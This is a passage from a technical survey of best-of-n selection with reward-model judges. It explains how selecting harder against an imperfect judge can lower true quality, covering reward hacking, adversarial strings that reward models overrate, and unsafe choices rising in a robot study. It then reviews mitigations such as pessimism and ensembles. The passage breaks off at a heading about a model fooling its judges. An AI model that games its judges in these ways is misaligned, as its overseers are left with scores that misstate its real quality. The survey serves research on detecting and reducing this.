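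The researchers found that the best achievable gain, the highest point on each reranker's curve, grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. By that rule, going from 4,800 comparisons to 38,400 adds 88% as much to the peak as going from 600 to 4,800, and going from 38,400 to about 300,000 adds 79% as much as that first increase. Each further gain is therefore smaller and requires about eight times as many labels.

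For the smallest reranker, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation between peaks, but plain log M explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain. The larger training sets also had more prompts, from two in the smallest to all 1,000 in the largest, with 300 comparisons per prompt. The benefit may therefore have come from the variety of prompts as much as from the number of comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues explain the result with a theorem. If the gold scores of different answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s, no selection method can gain more than

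s √(2 × the smaller of KL and log(1 + 2pM))

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit comes from how hard the method selects and the second from how much the comparisons can teach it. Once the second limit applies, sampling more candidates can't help. Nobody knows p for a real model, so the theorem does not tell a researcher which n to use, but it does imply that a reranker trained on more comparisons can make use of more candidates.

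The judge's scores for a single model's answers are close together. In a second version of the experiment, the researchers drew each label at random, using the preference probability implied by the gap between the judge's scores for two answers from the same model. This reversed 33.6% of the labels, so by the judge's scores, the higher-scoring answer had on average only a 66% chance of being preferred.

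### How many times the curve can turn

Khalaf and colleagues set out to prove that, as n grows, average quality either moves in one direction or turns exactly once. Their theorem covers any selection method with a strength setting, such as n, provided that true quality is bounded and that a stronger setting always shifts probability from lower scores towards higher ones, as it does in best-of-n. The theorem allows four patterns (rising, falling, rising then falling, and falling then rising), and which one occurs depends on whether quality is rising or falling with the score at the two ends of the judge's range.

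| Quality near the lowest scores | Quality near the highest scores | As n grows, the selected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | Keep improving |
| Rising | Falling | Improve, then get worse |
| Falling | Rising | Get worse, then improve |
| Falling | Falling | Get worse from the start |

The percentile example belongs in the second row, because quality has a slope of 1 at the bottom and −4 at the top.

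The theorem is too broad as stated. For example, suppose quality is u − u¹⁰ + u¹⁰⁰, which meets all the conditions and is rising at both ends. According to the table, the answers should keep improving. But average quality rises from 0.42 for one answer to 0.55 for the best of 4, falls to 0.45 for the best of 26, and rises again to 0.58 for the best of 100.

The conclusion does hold if quality changes direction at most once as the score rises. Quality then crosses any fixed level at most twice, and averaging it with the best-of-n weights can't add crossings. The average therefore can't rise, fall and rise again as n grows, because it would have to cross some level three times. A researcher can't be sure that a real judge meets this condition, so a drop between 4 and 16 candidates is a reason to stop at 4 but doesn't prove that 64 would be worse still.

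Khalaf and colleagues' experiment with trained proxies produced a variety of shapes. A 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model generated 12,600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and a reward model trained on human preferences served as the gold reward. The researchers trained proxies with only 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, either with correct labels or with 25% of the labels randomly reversed, and repeated each combination four times.

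Quality sometimes rose and then fell even with correct labels. The effect was stronger with reversed labels and more visible in proxies trained on less data. Some proxies picked worse answers from the start, so it was best to ignore them and return a random answer. With others, quality fell or levelled off, then improved at high n. Much of this may have happened because the proxies were weak. Each had about a thirtieth of the generator's parameters, while a 70B judge is far larger than the small model it ranks.

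### When the fall does not happen

The size of the judge's rare, extreme errors makes a large difference. Suppose a judge ranks answers perfectly, except that 1% of answers, good or bad, trigger a fault that adds a huge random bonus. If any candidate has the bonus, a candidate with the bonus wins, and its quality is average. The chance that no candidate has it is 0.99ⁿ. Multiplying this by the expected top quality gives the gain, in standard deviations:

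| Candidates | Chance that no candidate has the bonus | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 0.99 |
| 16 | 85% | 1.50 |
| 64 | 53% | 1.23 |
| 256 | 8% | 0.2 |

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They call an error heavy-tailed if the probability of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential, and light-tailed otherwise. Normal errors are light-tailed. As we raise the minimum score for keeping an answer, the average quality of the kept answers falls back to that of an unselected answer if the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavy tail. Average quality instead rises without limit if the error has a sufficiently light tail and quality has no upper limit.

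Scoring errors that are independent of answer quality can at most erase the gain from selection. Selection does worse than a random pick only if the reward model tends to overrate low-quality answers, for example by giving extra points for padding.

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed. They used Starling, a 7B reward model, to score 16,000 answers from a 7B Llama chat model, and the scores were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for strings of tokens that Starling would overrate. The highest-scoring string got 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and the Llama model had about one chance in 10⁵⁸² of writing it. Adversarial strings like this, or the gibberish that researchers found for Nemotron-70B-Reward, are a serious problem for training, which can move towards them step by step, but best-of-64 would almost never sample one.

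Scores from the newer Nemotron judge provide similar evidence. Aouad and colleagues plotted them for 8,192 answers to each of four prompts, and all four distributions stretched further towards low scores than high ones. This is evidence against occasional enormous bonuses, but overoptimization is still possible because the scores could look normal while the errors depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real errors probably aren't independent of quality. In the percentile example, quality falls even though every value lies between 0 and 1, which rules out heavy tails.

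Keeping the number of candidates small is a more dependable protection. If the judge goes wrong only in the top 1% of scores, best-of-4 picks from that range 4% of the time, best-of-16 15% of the time, and best-of-64 47% of the time. A fault in the top 5% already matters with 16 candidates, because 56% of picks then come from that range.

A stronger judge also helps, but a judge's strength depends on the task. On the programming test that Frick and colleagues used, InternLM2 7B chose the correct program in only 44% of pairs, so even best-of-2 would do worse than a single answer.

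### What to expect with 4 to 64 candidates

No published curve seems to show how human ratings change as a 70B reward model chooses among more answers from a small model, from 4 up to 64. Aouad and colleagues used their 70B judge as the gold reward, meaning they treated its scores as the true measure of quality, so they didn't test the judge's errors. Other experiments cover this range, but with different judges or different tasks.

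As the number of candidates grows, average results mostly keep rising or level off. In the earlier reranking experiment with Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy on both sets of mathematics problems was still rising between 16 and 64 candidates. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) reports that a weaker mathematics model kept gaining as n increased, while Llama 3.1 8B levelled off early. A weak model often gets every answer wrong when it writes only a few, so a larger set is more likely to include a correct answer for the judge to choose. Levelling off isn't overoptimization if the larger set contains no better answers.

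Image generators show the same pattern. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) had a vision-language model choose among up to 32 images for each of 398 prompts, and average accuracy was still rising at 32. Accuracy fell only on prompts that asked for new objects, where it peaked at 20 images and was 0.6 points lower at 32. On a set of hard prompts, accuracy rose up to about 120 images, then stayed flat.

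Answer quality seems to fall more often when the judge is weak. Frick and colleagues let reward models choose among up to 32 answers with checkable results, and on programming tasks many of the models chose worse answers as the number of candidates grew. *APLOT* (2025) reports something similar for chat. It trained 8B reward models on 40,000 comparisons and used a 27B model as the gold reward. When a 7B Qwen model wrote the answers, the gold score of the answers chosen by several of the judges levelled off or fell beyond a KL divergence of 2, or about 19 candidates.

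In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) sampled up to 405 answers from models with 2 billion parameters. Of the reward models they compared, the one trained with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss picked the answers that the gold judge rated lowest. Both papers propose a new way to train reward models, so the researchers had an incentive to favor experiments where the usual ones do badly.

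In an informal experiment on the MATH problems, using a small generator and a classifier trained to recognize correct solutions, answer quality showed the usual rise and then fall as selection got harder. The researcher then tried a judge that was slightly biased towards worse solutions. Where two solutions scored almost the same, the bias decided the winner. This lowered the share of correct answers considerably before the original classifier's scores changed much. A small bias can therefore substantially reduce accuracy when choosing among a single model's answers, because their scores are often close.

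The most detailed recent results come from robot control. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements at each decision. A simulator predicted the result of each sequence, and the system carried out the one with the best predicted combination of progress and safety. The researchers deliberately made the simulator inaccurate in three ways and tested the system on 60 tasks.

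| All 60 tasks | One proposal | 75 proposals, inaccurate simulator | 75 proposals, accurate simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed safely | 43.8% | 47.0% | 49.8% |
| Broke a safety rule | 10.3% | 9.1% | 4.5% |

On average, selection with the inaccurate simulator still helped. It gave about half of the possible gain in safe completion, but only a fifth of the possible reduction in safety violations.

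The falls were in particular groups of tasks. In one group that tested safety around people, safe completion dropped from 82% (41 of 50) with 30 proposals to 70% (35 of 50) with 75. Chance could easily produce this difference, and Khattar and colleagues chose to report this group because it showed a fall. They found stronger evidence by replaying the same decisions with different numbers of proposals. The system considered only movements that the simulator predicted to be safe, yet the number of unsafe choices rose from 95 with five proposals to 161 with 75. This is the winner's curse, because a larger set contains more unsafe movements that look both safe and effective.

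The formula from Gao and colleagues roughly estimates how much choosing the wrong n reduces the gain. This table shows the gain as a share of the highest possible gain, depending on where the peak is.

| Number of candidates at the peak | Best of 4 | Best of 16 | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 51% | −52% |
| 16 | 83% | 100% | 90% |
| 64 | 69% | 94% | 100% |
| 1,024 | 55% | 80% | 93% |

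Selecting from more candidates does serious harm only if answer quality peaks at very few candidates, which would mean the judge is poor for the task. If quality peaks at 16 candidates or more, going up to 64 loses at most a tenth of the gain. In the earlier example with human ratings, best-of-16 gained about one point, so the loss would be at most about 0.1 points. For a large judge on ordinary chat prompts, the most likely downside of using 64 candidates instead of 16 is therefore four times the computation for little or no improvement.

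A loss of 0.1 points is also hard to detect. If the ratings of the two picks vary independently with a standard deviation of 1.5, a researcher needs about 3,500 prompts for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. A test on 200 prompts can reveal a collapse but not a slow decline. Testing each type of prompt separately is worthwhile because a large fall on programming tasks could disappear in an average over mostly chat prompts. The researcher should choose the types before looking at the results, because with enough types some will show a fall by chance.

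Measuring the curve does not require a new experiment for each n. Suppose the small model has written N answers to a prompt, people have rated all of them, and the judge has ranked them from 1 (lowest score) to N (highest). The answer with rank i is the top scorer in a random set of n with probability

C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Averaging the human ratings with these weights gives the expected quality of best-of-n for every n up to N. The blue-sky table at the start of this section uses this calculation with N = 4. OpenAI's WebGPT project used the method in 2021, and Gao and Aouad both adopted it because it is much less noisy than drawing a few sets at random.

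With 16 rated answers to each of 100 prompts, or 1,600 ratings in total, a researcher can plot the whole curve from 1 to 16 candidates, but not beyond 16. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) addresses the related problem of predicting, before anyone runs the selection, how much mild selection will improve human ratings.

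## Selection rules that reduce overoptimization

Besides keeping n small, researchers can use rules that consider many candidates but don't always return the top-scoring one. Most of these rules have a setting for how much to rely on the judge's scores, and choosing that setting well usually requires some measure of true quality.

### Drawing at random, weighted by score

Soft best-of-n samples and scores n candidates, then draws one at random with probability

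P(yᵢ) = exp(λ r(x, yᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(λ r(x, yⱼ))

At λ = 0 every candidate has the same chance, and as λ grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n. Adding the same number to every score changes nothing, so the rule works with a judge like Nemotron-70B-Reward, whose scores have no natural zero. This is how it treats the four answers about the blue sky:

| Candidate | Judge's score | Human rating | Chance with λ = 0.2 | Chance with λ = 1 |
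|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −21.0 | 6 | 20% | 2% |
| B | −17.5 | 7 | 40% | 80% |
| C | −24.5 | 3 | 10% | 0.1% |
| D | −19.0 | 8 | 30% | 18% |
| Average rating of the pick | | | 6.70 | 7.15 |

Best-of-4 always returns B, which people rated 7. With λ = 1 the average is slightly higher because the program sometimes returns D, and with λ = 0.2 it is lower because the program returns A and C too often. Ordinary best-of-3 averaged 7.25 on the same answers, so using one fewer candidate would have helped more than setting λ = 1.

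Soft best-of-n takes as much compute as best-of-n, since the judge still scores every candidate. It also lowers quality somewhat when the scores are accurate. Suppose 70% of users prefer answer A to answer B, and the judge's scores reflect this exactly. Always returning A satisfies 70% of users, while returning A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time satisfies only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%.

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, analyze when the trade is worthwhile. They convert the judge's scores and the true quality to percentiles between 0 and 1, and define regret as the gap in average quality between the best possible answers and the ones the rule returns. They prove that

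regret ≤ √ε (√C₁ + √C₂) + √(2 log(1 + (C₁ − 1)/n)) + (log C₂)/λ

C₁ is 1 divided by the probability that the small model writes one of the judge's top-scoring answers, and C₂ is the same for the truly best answers. The first term comes from the judge's errors, the second shrinks as n grows, and the third comes from choosing at random. The error ε is the judge's average squared error when λ is near 0 and rises towards its largest squared error as λ grows. Ordinary best-of-n removes the third term, but its first term depends on the judge's largest error. The soft rule can therefore have the smaller bound when the judge's worst errors are much larger than its typical ones, while best-of-n has the smaller bound when the judge makes no errors.

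The bound explains the trade-off, but we can't use it to set λ in practice. If C₁ and C₂ are both 100, the first term for best-of-n is 20√ε. Regret can't exceed 1, so the bound is informative only if the judge never misplaces an answer by more than 5 percentiles. A smaller bound on regret also doesn't prove that a rule performs better.

In their experiment, a 1-billion-parameter model answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, and a prompted language model gave the gold scores for harmlessness. With a weak 7B judge, answers got worse as n rose towards 256, and the soft rule reduced the damage. The effect was small, because all the scores with this judge lay between roughly 0.48 and 0.52. With a stronger 8B judge, scores rose to about 0.85, so replacing the judge helped far more than using the soft rule.

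### Tuning the setting on gold scores

Khalaf and colleagues propose HedgeTune, which chooses the setting once from a sample of answers that have both a judge's score and a gold score. The gold scores can come from a judge too expensive for everyday use. HedgeTune converts the judge's scores to percentiles and finds the setting at which selecting slightly harder no longer changes average quality. For soft best-of-n, this happens when score and quality have zero covariance among the answers the rule returns. λ should go up if higher-scoring answers in that group are still better, and down if they are worse.

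The same method can tune Best-of-Poisson, a rule that Khalaf and colleagues introduce. For each prompt, the rule draws a random whole number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds 1, and runs ordinary best-of-n with that many candidates, so it uses μ + 1 candidates on average. Its KL divergence from the small model is within 0.007 of the theoretical minimum for the average score it achieves. Since μ needn't be a whole number, the rule also allows very gentle selection, such as 1.5 candidates on average. However, it does not achieve higher scores than best-of-n with the same average number of candidates. With an average of four, its picks reach the 77th percentile of the judge's scores, while best-of-4 reaches the 80th.

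The earlier percentile example, where true quality is u − 0.5u¹⁰, allows a comparison of all three rules at their best settings.

| Rule | Setting | Average number of candidates | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, too many candidates | n = 64 | 64 | 0.55 |
| Best-of-n, tuned | n = 6 | 6 | 0.67 |
| Best-of-Poisson, tuned | μ = 6.5 | 7.5 | 0.66 |
| Soft best-of-n, tuned | λ = 8, on percentiles | 64 | 0.66 |

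Tuning λ repairs the damage from using 64 candidates, but tuning n does so at a tenth of the cost.

For their main result, Khalaf and colleagues had a 1.4-billion-parameter model write 60,000 answers to a single prompt. They set true quality equal to the judge's score except in the top 5%, where they made it fall as the score rose. Soft best-of-n with the best λ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. The difference starts at about 50 candidates, when 92% of best-of-n's picks come from the faulty top 5%, so this is a gain over best-of-n with a badly chosen n. In their experiments with trained judges, tuned soft best-of-n reached the same peak as best-of-n and stayed there.

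HedgeTune assumes that average quality has at most one turning point. If there are more, it could settle on a low point instead of a peak, so a researcher who has gold scores should plot the whole curve before accepting HedgeTune's result.

Tuning is also harder when quality has several parts. Khattar and colleagues tried soft selection in robot experiments, with 75 proposals and four values of the setting. No single value gave both the most safe completions and the fewest safety violations under every type of simulator error. Khattar and colleagues describe the benefit of soft selection as modest.

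### Distrusting unfamiliar answers

Another approach is pessimism, which gives less credit to a high score when the judge might be wrong. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, apply it to the whole distribution of answers. Their rule, InferenceTimePessimism, gives each candidate a weight

weight(y) = max(0, (r(x, y) − k) / b)

where b controls the caution and the program picks the cutoff k so that the weights average 1. Candidates below the cutoff have no chance. Above it, the chance grows in a straight line with the score, whereas in soft best-of-n it grows exponentially, so one extreme score has less influence.

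With b = 1, the cutoff for the blue-sky answers is −20.25. B then has a 69% chance of being selected and D a 31% chance, which gives an average rating of 7.31. This is higher than the average for any other rule so far, but the example favors this rule because the two worst answers fall below the cutoff.

The guarantee depends on the judge's typical error ε on the small model's answers, and on a number C that is large when the small model rarely writes good answers. With the right b and enough candidates, regret is at most a constant times √C × ε, and Huang and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee substantially less. Best-of-n can't match this in the worst case, even with the ideal n, because its regret shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3). Cutting the judge's error to an eighth would cut the guaranteed regret to an eighth under the new rule, but only to a quarter under best-of-n.

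For any fixed b, quality never falls below a guaranteed level as candidates are added, though it can still decline if it starts above that level. The best b depends on ε and C, which nobody knows for a real judge, so a researcher has to tune it.

Huang and colleagues tested the rule with up to 8,192 answers per problem from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy compared with a single answer.

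| Judge | GSM8K, best-of-n | GSM8K, pessimism | MATH, best-of-n | MATH, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4B | −5.6 | +0.9 | +3.3 | +3.4 |
| Gemma-based, 2B | +4.1 | +5.6 | +15.4 | +18.4 |
| Llama-based, 3B | +12.1 | +12.0 | +41.7 | +41.5 |
| ArmoRM, 7B | +13.1 | +12.4 | +21.7 | +26.7 |

Pessimism prevented a clear loss with the weakest judge and made little difference with the 3B judge. The comparison is biased toward pessimism because the researchers chose the best b for each case but kept n at 8,192 for best-of-n. Their theory also predicts that a well-tuned best-of-n is near-optimal when answers are simply right or wrong, as they are here.

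Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that this rule is too conservative, because it holds back every unusual answer whether or not the judge is likely to misjudge it. They penalize individual answers instead. A small network learns to predict the judge's hidden state for ordinary answers from the generator. It predicts poorly when an answer is unlike those, so the size of its error indicates how unfamiliar the answer is. The program then picks the candidate with the highest

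r(x, y) − w × (prediction error)

after putting both quantities on a common scale. Training needs prompts and sampled answers but no labels. Scoring takes extra computation of the same order as running the judge.

The network was trained on GSM8K answers from Llama 3.2 3B, with OASST as the judge, and was also tested on two harder problem sets. Each cell shows the highest accuracy at any n up to 512, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

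| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Judge and penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

The paper reports GSM8K gains of 4.2% and 15.5%. Both are relative gains for the combined method's peak, the first over the judge's peak and the second over the judge's result with 512 candidates. When both methods use 512 candidates, the combined method leads by 9.6 percentage points.

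On the harder sets, ignoring the judge worked best, which mainly shows that the judge was poor on them. Some of the benefit may also come from formatting, because the instructions required a final line with the numerical answer. In one example, the judge ranked a long, wrong solution without that line first among 1,000 answers, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. A better judge might have helped as much. In the earlier experiment by Guo and colleagues, an 8B Skywork judge reached 85.2% on GSM8K with 64 answers from the same generator, although the two studies may have prompted it differently.

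The larger predictor networks reproduced the judge's hidden states more closely but led to slightly worse selections, apparently because they also predicted these states well for unusual answers. Replacing the judge's hidden states with those of a random network removed the improvement in peak accuracy.

### Favoring answers close to the others

Another sign that an answer is unusual is that it differs from the other candidates. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2025), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, add a bonus for similarity and return the candidate with the highest

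r(x, y) + w × (average similarity of y to all n candidates)

Minimum Bayes risk decoding, an older method from machine translation, uses only the second term. A small model turns each answer into a vector, and the similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Suppose that in the blue-sky example, B has an average similarity of 0.60 and D has 0.85. B's score is 1.5 points higher, so D wins when w exceeds 1.5 / (0.85 − 0.60) = 6.

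Jinnai and colleagues list as a drawback that comparing every pair of answers takes a number of steps that grows with n². Yu and colleagues call such a method impractical even for moderate n. With cosine similarity, the program can avoid this problem by scaling every vector to length 1, averaging them once, and comparing each answer with that average. This gives exactly the same result in a number of steps proportional to n.

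The experiments used a 7B and a 3B generator, up to 128 candidates, and three weak judges whose rankings correlated at only 0.32 to 0.40 with the gold reward model's. The regularized rule beat both best-of-n and similarity alone in most settings. A model trained with DPO on the responses it selected also scored higher than one trained on best-of-n selections. The gold reward model graded most of these results, and there was no human evaluation.

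The best w ranged from 0.05 to 20, depending on the judge and the dataset, so a value that worked in one project can't be relied on in another. Tuning w on a development set with gold scores solves this, and about ten prompts were enough to find a good value.

The rule relies on typical answers being sound. It could fail when most of the small model's answers share a mistake, or when a user wants something original. For problems with a single final answer, majority vote applies the same idea and has no weight to tune.

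### Combining several judges

An ensemble averages out mistakes that only some of its reward models make. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They combined the scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. The reward models had 44 million parameters each and were used to choose among up to 12,500 answers from a 1.4B generator, with a 7B reward model as the gold reward.

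At the largest n, ensembles beat the average single model by about 30% when the training labels were correct and about 75% when the researchers reversed a quarter of them. Ranking outputs by the judges' lowest score or with the disagreement penalty showed no overoptimization. Ranking by the mean still showed it with the reversed labels, because one judge's large error can raise the mean.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues reached a less favorable conclusion using human preference data in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They pretrained five copies of a language model from scratch and made five reward models from each. For the largest size (3 billion parameters), this table gives the win rates over answers produced without selection, as judged by a larger reward model.

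| Judge | Summaries, best of 64 | Chat, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five with the same pretraining | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five with different pretraining | 90.0% | 81.6% |

Using reward models from different pretraining runs helped because their errors were less alike. Two reward models from the same run chose the same summary out of 16 in 57% of cases, compared with 40% for two from different runs.

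Even the judges in these ensembles shared errors. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble, about half of a chat model's answers were in list form, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries roughly doubled in length. The judges all scored these changes as improvements, so penalizing disagreement couldn't prevent them. Best-of-n changes a model's answers much less than reinforcement learning does, but it can exploit the same shared preferences.

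To see the limit, suppose true quality and each judge's error have a standard deviation of 1, and any two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5.

| Judges | Correlation of mean score with quality | True gain from best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 1.25 |
| 5, errors correlated at 0.5 | 0.79 | 1.40 |
| Any number, errors correlated at 0.5 | at most 0.82 | at most 1.44 |
| 5, independent errors | 0.91 | 1.61 |

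Using more than five judges adds almost no benefit here, but making their errors less similar would help much more. Nemotron-70B-Reward and its 2025 successor would probably make a poor pair because of their shared origins.

Ensembles also need comparable scores. Each Bradley-Terry judge's scores include an arbitrary constant, which doesn't affect which answer has the highest mean but makes the lowest score across judges meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues added a term to the training loss that keeps scores near zero. With existing judges, a researcher can standardize each judge's scores for a prompt by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation.

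Later work has mostly tried to reduce the compute that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes two designs: several small output layers share one network, or each reward model adds a small set of trained weights to a common base. The second design worked better against overoptimization. Researchers have also averaged the parameters of several reward models into one, which takes no more compute to run than a single reward model. These designs start from a shared network, so they lack the diversity that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

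### With one 70B judge and no human labels

Ordinary best-of-n with about eight candidates is the best choice for a researcher who has one 70B judge, a small generator and no human labels. HedgeTune requires gold scores, and so does tuning the weight in any of the other rules, because the judge's own scores don't show where it is wrong. An ensemble requires more judges. The unfamiliarity penalty comes closest to working without labels, but it requires the judge's hidden states, which aren't available from a hosted copy that returns only scores. Its weight also still has to be set, and Yu and colleagues tested it only with a much weaker judge.

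Eight candidates is a good choice because it works reasonably well whether quality peaks at a small or large number of candidates. By the formula from Gao and colleagues, best-of-8 achieves 86% of the highest possible gain if the peak is at 4 candidates, 96% if it is at 16, and 85% if it is at 64. Best-of-4 does much worse than best-of-8 if the peak is at 64, and best-of-16 does much worse if it is at 4. These figures are only a rough guide because the formula was fitted to other reward models.

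Before the judge scores anything, a program should discard answers that hit the output limit or repeat themselves. If the top two scores are nearly equal, returning the answer more similar to the other candidates breaks the tie with little extra compute, though no experiment here tested that version of the rule. Someone with access to a second, unrelated judge for a hundred prompts could use its scores to tune n, but would then need a different judge to grade the final system.

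## When the same judge selects and grades

Best-of-n returns the candidate that the judge scores highest, so scores from the same judge will rise even if selection doesn't improve quality. Suppose all 16 candidates for a prompt are equally good, and their scores differ only by random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The returned answer will score 1.77 points higher on average than a single, separate answer from the same model. It will also outscore that answer on 94% of prompts, because the highest scorer among 17 equally good answers is one of the 16 candidates 16 times out of 17.

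Real judges' scores also reflect quality. In the winner's-curse example, only 1.25 points of best-of-16's 2.50-point gain in score came from better quality. If a second judge with equally large errors grades the same answers, the gain it reports depends on how similar its errors are to the first judge's. With a correlation of ρ between the two judges' errors, the second judge reports

1.25 + 1.25ρ

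The table also gives approximate win rates against a single answer from the same model.

| Measured by | Gain from best-of-16 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| The judge that selected | 2.50 | 94% |
| A second judge, errors correlated at 0.5 | 1.87 | 85% |
| A second judge, independent errors | 1.25 | 74% |
| True quality | 1.25 | 83% |

The independent judge estimates the average gain correctly but understates the win rate, because random errors pull win rates towards 50%. The correlated judge's win rate is close to the true rate only because its two faults happen to cancel. If the candidates were all equally good, as in the first example, the correlated judge would still report a gain of 0.88 points.

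A second judge's gain is hard to interpret for a more general reason. Measured in standard deviations of its own scores, the gain is

r₁₂ × eₙ

where r₁₂ is the within-prompt correlation between the two judges' scores and eₙ is the expected top score from the reranking section. Quality does not appear in this formula. Two judges may agree because both recognize good answers or because both like long ones, and the reported gain is the same either way. Only human ratings or correct answers can distinguish the two.

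### Selecting, copying and training

A researcher can reuse a judge in three ways, and each inflates the results by a different amount. The inflation is largest when the judge also reranks the outputs, because the scoring errors that help an output win, including random ones, also raise its final grade.

When a small reranker is trained on the judge's scores, the judge's errors inflate its grade only if it has learned to reproduce them. In the earlier example, where the reranker's scores had a correlation of 0.8 with the judge's, best-of-4 improved quality by 0.33 standard deviations, but the judge's own score rose by 0.8 × 1.03 = 0.82. That score would rise by the same amount even if it were unrelated to quality.

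After a researcher fine-tunes the small model on pairs the judge labelled, the judge grades the model's new answers without selecting among them. Its random errors average out, but its consistent errors remain. Suppose a bulleted list adds 2 points to the score, as in an earlier example, and people are indifferent to lists. Training on the judge's labels might raise the share of answers with lists from 20% to 60%. The average score would then rise by 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 points with no change in quality.

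Unlike selection, training can fail to raise the judge's score, so a higher score after training shows that the model learned something the judge rewards. The Stanford project labelled 400 pairs with Nemotron-70B-Reward and graded the result with the same model, but its 53.7% win rate is weak evidence even of that.

Testing on new prompts doesn't solve the problem. Held-out prompts detect memorization, because a model that has memorized good answers to its training prompts will do worse on others. But a habit of writing lists carries over to new prompts, so the score rises by the same 0.8 points on those. With best-of-n, held-out prompts make no difference, because the judge selects the output for each new prompt too.

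### Evidence from machine translation

Translation researchers have used human raters to study this problem. Their automatic metrics are often neural networks that score a translation, much as a reward model scores an answer. To select a translation with a metric, they often use minimum Bayes risk decoding, in which the metric measures how similar the candidates are to each other.

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, tested this on English-to-Chinese translation. They generated 20 candidates for each text with a 7B model and used different metrics to select among them. The table compares the results with greedy decoding.

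| Graded by | Greedy | Selected with COMET | Selected with BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 87.22 | 88.38 | 87.06 |
| BLEURT | 72.89 | 72.55 | 74.33 |
| XCOMET | 87.27 | 87.95 | 87.61 |
| MetricX (lower is better) | 1.40 | 1.30 | 1.29 |
| chrF | 43.23 | 39.75 | 38.91 |

COMET and BLEURT each scored their own selections highest and the other's slightly below the greedy translations. Scores from XCOMET and MetricX, which are also neural networks, rose for both sets of selections. chrF, which counts short character sequences shared with a human translation, fell by about 4 points. That alone doesn't show that the translations got worse, because chrF also penalizes good translations that use different words. By a rule of thumb from earlier research, a gain of more than one COMET point means that people would prefer the new system more than 90% of the time, but such rules no longer hold when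 COMET selected the translations.

Prompted and other language-model judges behaved similarly. When Prometheus 2, a 7B judge, selected Chinese-to-English translations, the average rating it gave rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while the COMET score fell from 81.58 to 80.78.

Human ratings confirm that these gains were partly false. One 2024 entry to WMT, an annual competition for translation systems, used COMET to select its translations. Pombal and colleagues report that it ranked first in all 11 language pairs on automatic metrics, but not in human ratings. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) had people rate translations selected by a single metric. The raters saw no general improvement over greedy decoding, and sometimes the selected translations were worse.

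Translations selected with an ensemble of metrics did improve in the human ratings, so the problem was not selection itself. Human raters in earlier evaluations had also preferred metric-based selection to greedy decoding. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) reports that a round-robin vote between candidates agreed with human judgments much better than standard selection methods did.

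The competition's organizers now treat reranking as a known source of bias. According to the page for EMNLP 2025, the conference where the competition took place, they planned to have a panel of language models produce the automatic ranking to reduce metric bias. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) still warned that the automatic results might favor systems that rerank, and said the human ranking would replace them.

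Using a metric to choose training data caused less distortion than using it to choose outputs. Pombal and colleagues trained copies of a 2B Gemma model on 80,000 translation examples, chosen from 10 million either at random or by one of three metrics. Most metrics, including chrF, gave better scores to filtering than to random choice, so the improvement was probably real. But each metric gave the best score to the model trained on its own choices, so the scores can't be used to tell which filter was best.

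They also tried to correct COMET's scores after selection. Their method learns how COMET's scores relate to other metrics' scores on translations that no metric selected, then uses those other metrics to predict what COMET would normally give. The benefit was small. The corrected scores reached 0.685 on a 0-to-1 measure of how well a metric's ranking of strong systems matched the human ranking, compared with 0.678 for COMET's original scores. The other neural metrics scored only about 0.65, so replacing COMET with one of them would not have helped.

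### A model that learned to fool its judges

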